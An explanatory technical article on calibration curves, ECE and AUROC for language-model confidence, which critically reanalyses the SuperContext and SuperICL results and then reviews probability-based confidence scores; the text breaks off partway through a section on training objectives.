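# Confidence and accuracy curves in language models: when a positive relation is enough to route decisions

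## What confidence, accuracy and calibration curves measure

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that a model's answer is correct. Accuracy is the share of answers in a set that are correct. A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots accuracy against confidence. For language models the curve often rises, meaning that answers with higher confidence are right more often.

A rising curve suggests that a system could act on its high-confidence answers and handle the rest another way. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a disease-diagnosis network, which should hand a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "calibration law" for the rising curves it plots for ChatGPT and Llama 2, although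 these show an observed pattern, not a theorem. Whether such a pattern justifies handing cases over depends on what the curve shows, and "confidence tracks accuracy" can mean at least four different things.

### Two kinds of model

A fine-tuned classifier does one task and can choose only from that task's short list of labels. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) made such classifiers from ELECTRA-large, a model with 334 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They first trained it on general English text in which a small second network had replaced some words with plausible fakes, and ELECTRA learned to predict which words were original. They then discarded the second network, added a simple classifier on top of ELECTRA, and fine-tuned the combination by training it further on labelled examples of a single task. One copy might sort film reviews into positive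 and negative, and another might judge whether one sentence follows from another.

A general language model such as ChatGPT or Llama 2 needs no separate training for each task. The user describes the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Confidence is harder to measure for these models than for a classifier. A classifier outputs a probability for each label, but a general model outputs text, so the developer has to decide how to obtain a confidence score.

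### Where the number comes from

Confidence scores have four common sources. One is a classifier's probabilities. The classifier gives each label a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Guo and colleagues use the highest probability, which belongs to the chosen label, as the confidence.

A general language model computes a probability for each token it writes, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often correct for length or average over tokens, as *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) does.

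Stated confidence, which most papers call "verbalised confidence", is what a model writes when asked how sure it is. One prompt in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a scale from 0% to 100%. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead lists ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a range of probabilities.

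Agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one when a model is asked the same question several times. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) use this share as the confidence in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, so six matching answers out of eight give a confidence of 0.75.

Label and token probabilities both count as probability-based confidence. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy well while its stated confidence matches it badly, or the other way round. A calibration curve therefore describes one model with one source of confidence on one set of questions.

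### From scores to a curve

A single answer is either right or wrong, so checking a confidence of 0.8 requires a group of answers. The usual procedure is to run the model on questions with known answers, record its confidence and whether it was right for each, and sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Each bin's average confidence and accuracy give one point on the curve.

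A model is perfectly calibrated when its accuracy equals its confidence at every confidence level, so that 80 of 100 answers with confidence 0.8 are right. On a plot of accuracy against confidence, all its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

Take an invented model that answers 1,000 questions and only ever produces three scores.

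| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.96 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The curve rises at every step, and every point lies below the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the gaps into one figure by averaging them, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, with *n* answers in *M* bins and |B_m| answers in bin *m*,

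$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the table, ECE is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.105, so confidence and accuracy are about ten percentage points apart on average. ECE doesn't measure the direction of the gap, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same ECE.

### Comparing answers in pairs

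Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the measure this way to radiologists. With *n₊* correct answers and *n₋* wrong ones, their formula reads

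$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} S(c_i, c_j)$$

where *c_i* is the confidence of a correct answer, *c_j* that of a wrong one, and *S* is 1 if *c_i* is higher, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. Their own example had one reader rate 109 brain scans from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". There were 51 abnormal and 58 normal cases, hence 2,958 pairs. The pairs scored 2,642 points in all, which gives 0.893. Put correct answers in place of the abnormal scans and wrong answers in place of the normal ones, and the arithmetic is the same.

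The invented model has 760 correct and 240 wrong answers, which give 182,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 106,500 pairs and ties in 51,400. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is about 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This is an ordinary value. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results on realistic factual questions and finds most AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85.

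All of this assumes that someone has marked each answer right or wrong. This is easy when the answer is a label. For free text, researchers often measure how similar the answer is to a reference and count it as correct if the similarity is above a cut-off. The choice of cut-off can change which confidence score looks best. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared several confidence and uncertainty scores for GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions. The score based on the probability of the whole answer looked worse than the others when the cut-off was below 0.2 and best when it was above 0.8. They saw no principled way to choose the cut-off.

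### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim a rising curve supports is a positive correlation, meaning that higher confidence tends to go with correct answers over the whole data set. Accuracy can still fall as confidence rises over part of the range. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of the scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their accuracies are 40%, 80%, 60% and 85%. The correlation is positive, but a developer who raises the acceptance threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 discards 100 answers and lowers the accuracy of the remainder from 75% to 72.5%.

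Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote an early psychologist, Henmon, who found a positive correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy but still judged confidence an unreliable index of accuracy. They also explain that the size of a correlation is a poor guide because it depends both on how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones and on how readily that person reports high confidence. AUROC avoids this problem, but it tends to change with the difficulty of the task. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on human data, including correlations and AUROC, and found that many depend strongly on task performance. A higher AUROC on an easier set of questions is therefore weak evidence of a better confidence score.

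If the relation is monotone, accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so raising the confidence threshold never lowers the average accuracy of the accepted answers. Huang and colleagues define a slightly stricter property, "rank-calibration", which requires accuracy to rise whenever confidence does. They prove that when answers are either right or wrong, a score with this property can be calibrated by changing its values without changing their order. In the table, replacing 0.65, 0.85 and 0.96 with 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 reduces ECE to zero. AUROC stays at 0.72 because the order of the answers does not change. This kind of correction is called recalibration, and it uses labelled data to map raw scores to observed accuracy.

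A monotone curve can be nearly flat. If accuracy is 58% on the less confident half of the answers and 62% on the more confident half, the relation is monotone, but AUROC is only 0.52.

Yona and colleagues give a clear example of calibration without discrimination, in which a model assigns confidence 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. But every pair of a correct and a wrong answer is tied, so AUROC is 0.5. The confidence score can't help choose among the answers, because any threshold accepts all of them or none.

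Confidence can also separate correct answers from wrong ones well but be poorly calibrated. A model that gave 0.3 to every correct answer and 0.2 to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 and terrible calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports several models whose confidence separated right from wrong well but whose ECE was high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found a milder mismatch when they asked 11 models to state their confidence. Accuracy rose strongly with confidence, but the models averaged 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

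### What the number has to decide

A developer can use a confidence score to decide whether to accept an answer, withhold it, send the question to another model, or send it to a person. Each of these actions may require the score to have a different property.

Accepting an answer because its confidence is high relies on the confidence value being accurate. Suppose a developer decides to accept any answer that is at least 95% likely to be right. Using the raw scores in the table, the developer accepts the 500 answers at 0.96, expecting 20 errors, and gets 50. Good ranking does not prevent this, and the developer could have caught it only by checking calibration or directly measuring accuracy above the threshold.

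Selective prediction means withholding doubtful answers, and coverage is the share of questions whose answers the system accepts. If the aim is to drop the least certain answers, only the order of the scores matters. Accepting only the top score in the table gives 50% coverage and 90% accuracy, while accepting the top two gives 80% coverage and 82.5% accuracy. How many correct answers are lost in reducing errors depends on discrimination. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that cutting errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

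This probably explains why Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, while Yona and colleagues want researchers to put discrimination first. A user who reads "80%" beside a single answer needs that number to be accurate, whereas a system that chooses which answers to hold back needs the answers ranked correctly and can separately measure the accuracy of those it keeps.

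In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes some questions to a more expensive one. This is worthwhile only if the second model is more accurate on those questions, by enough to justify its price. The first model's curves don't show how accurate the second model is. In the table, half of the 200 answers at 0.65 confidence are right. If the second model also gets half of those questions right, passing them on gains nothing, even if the first model's curve is steep.

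The same goes for human reviewers, whose time is usually scarcer. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) measures discrimination, calibration and selective prediction separately, and adds measures for human review: how many cases the system decides by itself, how accurate those decisions are, what share of would-be errors reaches the reviewer and what share of wrong decisions gets through. If the reviewer also sees the confidence score, the number itself can sway their judgement, so calibration matters again.

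Each of these measurements holds for the data that produced it. Guo and colleagues state the usual assumption that the data for training, adjusting the scores and testing all come from the same distribution. Under distribution shift, the questions the model receives in use differ from those used to fit it or choose the threshold. The curve can then flatten, dip or move away from the diagonal even though the model hasn't changed.

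## The 2024 curves for ChatGPT, Llama 2, ELECTRA-large and InstructGPT

The best-known "calibration law" plots compare one model's confidence with another model's performance. Yang and colleagues presented them at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, in a paper on a prompting method named SuperContext. The method adds a small classifier's answer and confidence to the prompt of a large language model, which then gives the final answer. The plots are a side analysis meant to show that the small model's confidence is useful information for the large model.

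### How SuperContext works

SuperContext grew out of an earlier method, SuperICL, which Xu, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (2023). Outsiders could not easily train GPT-3.5 on their own labelled data, and a prompt had room for only a few dozen solved examples, so most of the data went unused. SuperICL trains a small model on all of the data and gives the small model's output to the large one.

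SuperICL first fine-tunes RoBERTa-large, a classifier of about the same size as ELECTRA-large, on a single task. RoBERTa then labels 32 examples drawn at random from the training data. The prompt lists each example with RoBERTa's label, its confidence and the correct label, to show GPT-3.5 where RoBERTa goes wrong. The prompt ends with the test question and RoBERTa's label and confidence for it, and GPT-3.5 either keeps the label or overrides it. In one case, RoBERTa labeled two news sentences about a sniper suspect's court hearing as equivalent, with confidence 0.82. GPT-3.5 overrode the label on the ground that the sentences were about different people.

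SuperContext uses ELECTRA-large as the small model. Its "zero-shot" form omits the solved examples, so the prompt contains the task, the question, and ELECTRA's label and confidence. Yang and colleagues tried it with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and Llama2-7B-chat, a much smaller open model. They also ran some analyses on InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model.

The larger change was in the test data. Xu and colleagues mostly tested on data of the same kind as RoBERTa's training data, whereas Yang and colleagues studied performance on unfamiliar data.

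### The test and the main scores

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is a harder version of GLUE, a standard set of English language tasks. It keeps the training data for eight of the tasks and replaces the test data. For instance, a classifier trained on sentences from film reviews is tested on shopping reviews from Amazon and Flipkart, and one trained to spot ungrammatical sentences is tested on questions from school English exams. ELECTRA-large did best of the fine-tuned models compared, but its average score fell from 89.18 on data like its training data to 74.62 on the new data.

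For SuperContext, Yang and colleagues used samples from 15 such datasets, with 43,728 test questions for ChatGPT and 37,438 for Llama 2. The final row averages over datasets, so tasks with more datasets count for more.

| Task | What the model decides | ELECTRA alone | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT with SuperContext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a review positive or negative? | 94.84 | 94.83 | 95.19 |
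| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 87.30 | 41.54 | 87.24 |
| QNLI | Does a passage answer a question? | 82.66 | 81.82 | 82.91 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 78.45 | 68.56 | 78.71 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 63.60 | 60.23 | 63.87 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 78.08 | 43.23 | 78.65 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 80.74 | 72.61 | 78.75 |
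| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 40.29 | 39.05 | 41.47 |
| Average | | 79.86 | 66.67 | 80.05 |

SuperContext raised ChatGPT's average by more than 13 points and also beat ChatGPT prompted with 16 solved examples. Its gain over ELECTRA, the most relevant comparison for a developer who has already trained that model, was only 0.19 points, with a loss of about two points on STS-B. ChatGPT alone did worse than ELECTRA on every task, though by only a hundredth of a point on sentiment.

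Llama 2 looks better by this standard. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, it averaged 58.54 alone and 79.08 with SuperContext, while ELECTRA averaged 76.84 on the same tasks. ELECTRA averaged 79.86 in the ChatGPT experiments, presumably because they used different samples, and this difference matters when reading the plots.

Yang and colleagues also tested SuperContext on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Without SuperContext, ChatGPT correctly declined to answer 32.35% of those questions, compared with 54.65% with it. On the answerable questions, ChatGPT scored highest without SuperContext, at 79.35%. The plots cover only the eight classification tasks, not SQuAD 2.0.

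### Reading the plots

ChatGPT and Llama 2 each have a panel that sorts the test questions into six bins by confidence, from 0.4–0.5 to 0.9–1.0. Bars show the number of questions in each bin, and a line shows the large model's performance on them. Yang and colleagues describe the correlation between confidence and performance as positive in both panels.

The confidence on the horizontal axis is ELECTRA's. In slides from a February 2024 seminar, Yang and colleagues label the axis "confidence output of discriminative models", meaning classifiers such as ELECTRA. The line shows how the large model performs when it is given ELECTRA's label and confidence. Nobody prompted ChatGPT or Llama 2 for a confidence score or computed one from its token probabilities. A phrase like "the calibration law of ChatGPT" is therefore easy to misread, because the plot doesn't show whether ChatGPT's own confidence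 tracks its accuracy.

The vertical axis is harder to interpret. It is labeled "normalized performance", with no formula, and the underlying scores are of different kinds. In GLUE-X, as in GLUE, the CoLA score is the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, and the scores for some other tasks average two measures. ELECTRA's 40.29 on CoLA is therefore a correlation of about 0.40, not 40% accuracy. Any figure that combines such scores is only loosely related to the share of correct answers.

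This rules out the usual comparison with the diagonal. The performance axis is labelled up to 80 for ChatGPT and 75 for Llama 2, while the top bin holds answers with confidence above 0.9. If the axis showed plain accuracy, ELECTRA would be clearly overconfident in that bin. Because it shows a mixture, the size of the gap is unknown, and the plots are evidence only of whether performance rises or falls with confidence.

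Most of the questions fall in the top bin, between 0.9 and 1.0. For ChatGPT, the other five bins together hold fewer than 21,900 questions, so the left part of the line is based on much less data. The line also can't be used to choose between thresholds of 0.92 and 0.98, because both lie in the same bin.

The lowest bin may also cover fewer tasks than the rest of the curve. If ELECTRA's confidence is the highest softmax probability, it can't fall below 0.5 on a task with two labels, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Only MNLI, which has three labels, and STS-B, which Yang and colleagues (2022) turned into a five-way choice, could then contribute to the 0.4–0.5 bin, while the rest of the curve would come from eight tasks. However, *Improving In-Context Learning with Small Language Model Ensembles* (2024) describes the scores in both SuperICL and SuperContext as a sigmoid, which maps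 a single raw score to the range from 0 to 1. If each label gets its own sigmoid, the scores need not add up to 1, and any task could contribute to the lowest bin.

An appendix adds panels for ELECTRA-large and InstructGPT. ELECTRA's is the closest to an ordinary calibration curve, since it can compare a model's confidence with that same model's performance. InstructGPT's line rises overall but fluctuates at low confidence. With few answers in those bins, a few mistakes could move the line, so the fluctuations may be noise. The captions don't make clear whether the InstructGPT panel uses ELECTRA's confidence, as the main figure does, or InstructGPT's own. The two would support very different conclusions.

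### Why the curves look alike

When the prompt included ELECTRA's label, ChatGPT gave a different answer in only 3.02% of cases and Llama 2 in only 0.50%. Their curves therefore largely reflect ELECTRA's results. If both models had copied every label, their curves would still have risen wherever ELECTRA's did.

Yang and colleagues read the plots as a sign of "high consistency between those models". The models agree mostly because two of them were given ELECTRA's answer, so the panels can't count as separate confirmations of a law relating confidence to accuracy. They are better evidence that ELECTRA's confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones, even on data from unfamiliar sources. That narrower finding would still be useful to someone deploying ELECTRA.

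Comparing the two panels, Yang and colleagues observe that ChatGPT performs substantially better than Llama 2 above a confidence of 0.6. But if copying makes both lines mostly ELECTRA's, ChatGPT's skill can explain only a small part of the difference. Different test samples are the likelier explanation, because ELECTRA itself scored three points higher in the ChatGPT experiment than in the Llama 2 one.

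How much did the few departures from ELECTRA's label matter? The rates can be turned into approximate counts.

| | ChatGPT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 43,728 | 37,438 |
| Share with ELECTRA's label overridden | 3.02% | 0.50% |
| Number overridden | about 1,321 | about 187 |
| Share of overrides that corrected an error | 57.88% | 52.13% |
| Errors corrected | about 764 | about 98 |
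| Other overrides | about 556 | about 90 |

On a task with two labels, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so overriding raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. More than half of ChatGPT's were. Even if every wrong override replaced a correct answer, the net gain was about 208 correct answers, or roughly half a percentage point of plain accuracy. The published average rose by less because it weights the datasets differently and combines different measures.

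For Llama 2, the same calculation gives a gain of about eight answers in 37,438. Yang and colleagues describe its 52.13% as better than a random guess, but 187 tosses of a fair coin would often produce 52% heads. So few overrides also can't easily explain why Llama 2, given 16 solved examples, beat ELECTRA by more than two points, so the override figures probably come from the run without examples.

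Judging by the ChatGPT scores, the overrides helped most on CoLA, where SuperContext finished 1.18 points above ELECTRA. They made little net difference on MNLI and hurt performance on STS-B.

The 3% override rate is an average over the whole test, and the rate may differ between bins. Suppose 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1,321 overrides fell among 4,000 low-confidence questions. ChatGPT would then have chosen a quarter of the labels in that part of the plot, and the left end of the line would partly reflect its choices. The right end, which has most of the data, would still reflect ELECTRA's choices almost entirely. Yang and colleagues don't break the overrides down by confidence, but their predecessors did.

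### When the large model overrides the small one

Xu and colleagues counted GPT-3.5's overrides on three GLUE tasks, this time with familiar test data.

| | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of RoBERTa's labels overridden | 0.22% | 0.23% | 12.50% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 81.81% | 100% | 64.71% |

The perfect score on SST-2 comes from only two overrides, which is 0.23% of the 872 sentences in the development set. On MRPC, which has 408 sentence pairs, 33 of the 51 overrides were right.

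For MRPC, Xu and colleagues also plotted RoBERTa's confidence on all the questions beside its confidence on those where GPT-3.5 disagreed. The disagreements were concentrated at low confidence, which they take as a sign that GPT-3.5 uses the scores to identify when RoBERTa is uncertain. A simpler explanation that would also fit the plot is that the two models tend to disagree on questions that are hard for RoBERTa, whatever scores appear in the prompt.

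The printed examples show that overriding a low-confidence answer was not always safe. RoBERTa missed a contradiction between "Then he sobered" and "He was always sober", with confidence 0.7, and GPT-3.5 corrected it. On a pair of sentences about a stock and a discount, RoBERTa was right with confidence 0.6, but GPT-3.5 mishandled the negation and changed the answer to a wrong one.

If ChatGPT behaved the same way in SuperContext, it departed from ELECTRA's predictions mainly in the sparse bins on the left. This is plausible but unproven, because SuperICL used other models and familiar data, and included solved examples.

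### What the confidence score adds to the prompt

Yang and colleagues conclude from the rising curves that a prompt should contain the small model's confidence as well as its label. They also tested this by leaving the confidence out, which lowered ChatGPT's average from 80.05 to 78.43.

Nearly all of that gain comes from one task. Without the confidence, ChatGPT's scores on seven of the eight tasks were identical to ELECTRA's to two decimal places, most likely because it copied every label. Only MNLI differed, where ChatGPT fell more than ten points below ELECTRA. The whole gap between the two averages is therefore due to MNLI:

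$$79.86 - 78.43 = 1.43$$

Once the prompt included the confidence, ChatGPT's MNLI score came back to 87.24, just 0.06 below ELECTRA's. MNLI supplies two of the 15 datasets, so the remaining shortfall lowers the average by 0.06 × 2/15, or about 0.01. MNLI's share of the gain is then

$$\frac{1.43 - 0.01}{1.62} \approx 0.88$$

or nearly nine tenths. The other seven tasks together contribute 0.20 points, with small gains on six of them and the loss on STS-B.

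These numbers suggest that the confidence had two effects. On MNLI, a task ChatGPT is bad at, it mostly stopped ChatGPT from replacing correct labels with wrong ones. A developer could get the same result by using ELECTRA's labels alone. On the other tasks, ChatGPT seems to have overridden labels only when it was given the confidence, and this produced the 0.20-point gain. Only this second effect, which is small, would justify using two models.

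Llama 2 gives mixed support. On QNLI and QQP it did best when the prompt left the confidence out.

The SuperICL experiments help explain when a confidence score is useful to the large model. Xu and colleagues removed the scores, the solved examples, or both, but always kept RoBERTa's label for the test question.

| What the prompt includes besides RoBERTa's label | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
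| Nothing | 88.84 | 96.44 | 83.58 |
| Confidence | 88.89 | 96.44 | 83.59 |
| Solved examples | 88.75 | 96.67 | 83.09 |
| Confidence and solved examples | 89.31 | 96.79 | 86.03 |

Adding the confidence changed almost nothing without solved examples, but with them it added nearly three points on MRPC and less on the other two tasks. A model can make little use of a confidence of 0.82 without information about how often RoBERTa is right at 0.82, and the examples supply some of that information. Xu and colleagues also think the examples help GPT-3.5 learn to calibrate the confidence score. The zero-shot version of SuperContext gave ChatGPT no such examples, which may be why it gained so little on tasks other than MNLI.

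MRPC is a small test, though, and the results depend on which examples the prompt contains. Over five random draws of examples, SuperICL's accuracy ranged from 84.31% to 87.99%. It beat RoBERTa's 83.09% every time, but the range between draws is larger than the gain from adding the confidence.

### What a routing decision would still need

Yang and colleagues concluded that the small model's confidence and the large model's performance rise together, that the highest-confidence answers are much more accurate than the rest, and that the prompt should include both label and confidence. As an explanation, they speculated that the two kinds of model complement each other. They did not propose a threshold or claim that their curves justify one. In their abstract, they claimed better results on unfamiliar data and fewer hallucinations, but did not mention the curves.

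The paper omits much of what someone would need to use the curves for routing. It gives no correlation coefficient, ECE or AUROC for them, so neither the calibration nor the discrimination of ELECTRA's scores is known. The lines have no error bars, which matters most in the sparse bins. The paper also shows no curves for single tasks, although the scores range from about 40 on CoLA to 95 on SST-2, and mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a slope by itself.

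A developer who wants to pass ELECTRA's low-confidence cases to ChatGPT most needs to know how accurate ChatGPT is on those cases without ELECTRA's help. The plots show only how it does when given ELECTRA's answer. ChatGPT alone scores lower overall than ELECTRA on every task, which is a reason for caution, but it could still be more accurate on the questions where ELECTRA's confidence is lowest. A table of both models' separate accuracies in each confidence bin would show whether it is.

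Giving the large model the small one's answer can also lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues tried SuperICL on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models. GPT-3.5 alone got 54.69% right and RoBERTa got 30.78%, which is below the one in three expected from guessing. Together they got 47.44%. GPT-3.5 corrected many of RoBERTa's answers, but including those answers lowered its own accuracy by seven points. A developer who had compared the combined system only with RoBERTa would have seen a gain of almost 17 points and missed that GPT-3.5 did better by itself.

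Both methods send every question through both models, so neither saves any calls to the large model. Xu and colleagues list the added delay and cost among SuperICL's limitations. In January 2024 an anonymous reviewer of their paper suggested that, if overrides depend on the small model's confidence, the large model could answer mainly where that confidence is low. The reviewer also asked for a comparison of overrides with and without the scores in the prompt, which would help to show whether GPT-3.5 was responding to the scores or just disagreeing on hard questions. Xu and colleagues replied that they would add this comparison in the revision.

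## Confidence read from model probabilities, and how training changes it

The confidence scores in the SuperContext prompts came from a classifier's output probabilities. Chat models also compute probabilities as they write, so a developer who can see them gets a confidence score without asking the model how sure it is. How useful the score is depends on which probability the developer reads and on how the model was last trained.

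### The score from a classifier

With *z_k* as a classifier's raw score for label *k*, the softmax probability of that label is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and its raw scores are 2.0 for "follows", 0.5 for "neither" and −1.0 for "contradicts". Exponentiating the scores gives 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which sum to 9.41. The classifier's confidence in "follows" is then 7.39 / 9.41, or 0.79.

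Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the labels' raw scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would leave every probability unchanged. The probabilities must also sum to 1 even when no label fits, so a film-review classifier could give "positive" 0.95 on a page of a tax form. The score doesn't separately measure whether the text resembles the training data.

### The score from a generative model

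If the answer is a single letter or word, the usual confidence score is the probability of that token, which must first be found in the response. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions and searched each response for the first "A.", "B." and so on, then for looser matches. If the search failed, they recorded a confidence of zero and counted the answer as wrong.

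Formatting affects the raw probability too. A model may divide its probability between "Yes", "yes" and the first word of a longer sentence, all leading to the same answer. *Know When You're Wrong* corrects for this by dividing the probability *c* of the chosen label by the total for all permitted labels:

$$\hat{c}(y \mid x) = \frac{c(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} c(y' \mid x)}$$

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.10, the corrected confidence in "yes" is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. On a set of yes/no reading questions, this correction raised the AUROC of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 0.457 (worse than chance) to 0.788. It made almost no difference for another model, GLM-4-9B, but it takes so little computation that it is a sensible default.

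Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers. Multiplying the token probabilities penalises length. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and forty give 0.13. The common correction takes the *T*-th root of the product for an answer of *T* tokens, which gives 0.95 in both cases. But this is an average, so it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If 19 tokens have probability 0.99 and the twentieth, a date, has 0.30, the corrected score is still 0.93.

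Neither version handles paraphrase. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that could answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording may have a low probability even when the model almost always names the same city. They therefore sample 50 responses, group them by meaning and use the share of the largest group as the confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* instead asks the model whether its answer is correct, allows only "Yes" or "No", and computes the corrected probability of "Yes". This takes only one extra token, but it measures the model's judgement of a finished answer rather than the probability of writing it.

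### Early results from fine-tuned classifiers

The first careful studies of these scores in pre-trained language models were encouraging. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which have about 110 million parameters each, as classifiers for three tasks. They tested each model on held-out data from the same source as its training data and on a harder dataset from a different source, and averaged the results over five training runs.

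| Training data → unfamiliar test data | Model | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | BERT | 90.0% | 73.5% | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2% | 78.8% | 0.019 | 0.036 |
| Quora → Twitter (do two texts mean the same?) | BERT | 90.3% | 87.6% | 0.027 | 0.085 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1% | 86.7% | 0.023 | 0.096 |
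| SWAG → HellaSWAG (which ending is most plausible?) | BERT | 79.4% | 34.5% | 0.025 | 0.126 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5% | 41.7% | 0.018 | 0.119 |

On familiar data, confidence and accuracy differed by less than three percentage points on average. On unfamiliar data the gap grew in every case, and the loss of accuracy did not reliably predict by how much. RoBERTa lost only four points of accuracy on the Twitter pairs, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) quadrupled. Pre-training usually improved calibration, but ESIM, a much smaller model without pre-training, had a slightly lower ECE on Twitter than both pre-trained models.

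Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 and share the remaining 0.1 among the others. This cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 0.119 to 0.021 but raised it on SWAG from 0.018 to 0.088. To decide whether to use label smoothing, a developer would have to know in advance which kind of data to expect.

Two years later, *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) reported a wider comparison of ELECTRA, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and DeBERTa, using versions with 109 to 140 million parameters and six training runs each. The tasks were sentiment, inference between sentences and choosing a plausible ending, again with familiar and unfamiliar test sets. ELECTRA had the lowest ECE, or close to it, in all six settings. All five models were less well calibrated on unfamiliar data,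 XLNet most of all.

They measured ranking with the reversed pair proportion (RPP), the share of all ordered pairs of answers in which a correct answer has lower confidence than a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{RPP} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with the correct answer scored below the wrong one}}{(\text{number of answers})^2}$$

The invented model from the first section has 24,500 such pairs among its 1,000 answers, so its RPP is 0.0245. Lower is better, and ELECTRA had the lowest. However, RPP depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If no scores are tied and *a* is the accuracy,

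$$\mathrm{RPP} = a(1-a)(1-\mathrm{AUROC})$$

At a fixed AUROC of 0.80, RPP falls from 0.048 at 60% accuracy to 0.018 at 90%. ELECTRA also made the fewest errors, so its low RPP doesn't prove that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other models' did.

The SuperContext plots used ELECTRA-large. Xiao and colleagues found that large versions of the five models were generally a little worse calibrated than small ones on familiar data, but better on unfamiliar data. SuperContext used unfamiliar data, so this finding supports the choice of ELECTRA-large.

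### What the training objective rewards

These classifiers learned by maximum likelihood, as language models do in pre-training and in supervised fine-tuning (SFT, further training on example answers). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

Chat models usually go through another stage, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. The model writes its own answers, each answer gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to each question and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

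A small example shows the difference. Imagine many two-choice questions that a model can't tell apart, where option A is right 60% of the time. The model chooses A with probability *p*. With *q* = 0.6, the expected log loss and reward are

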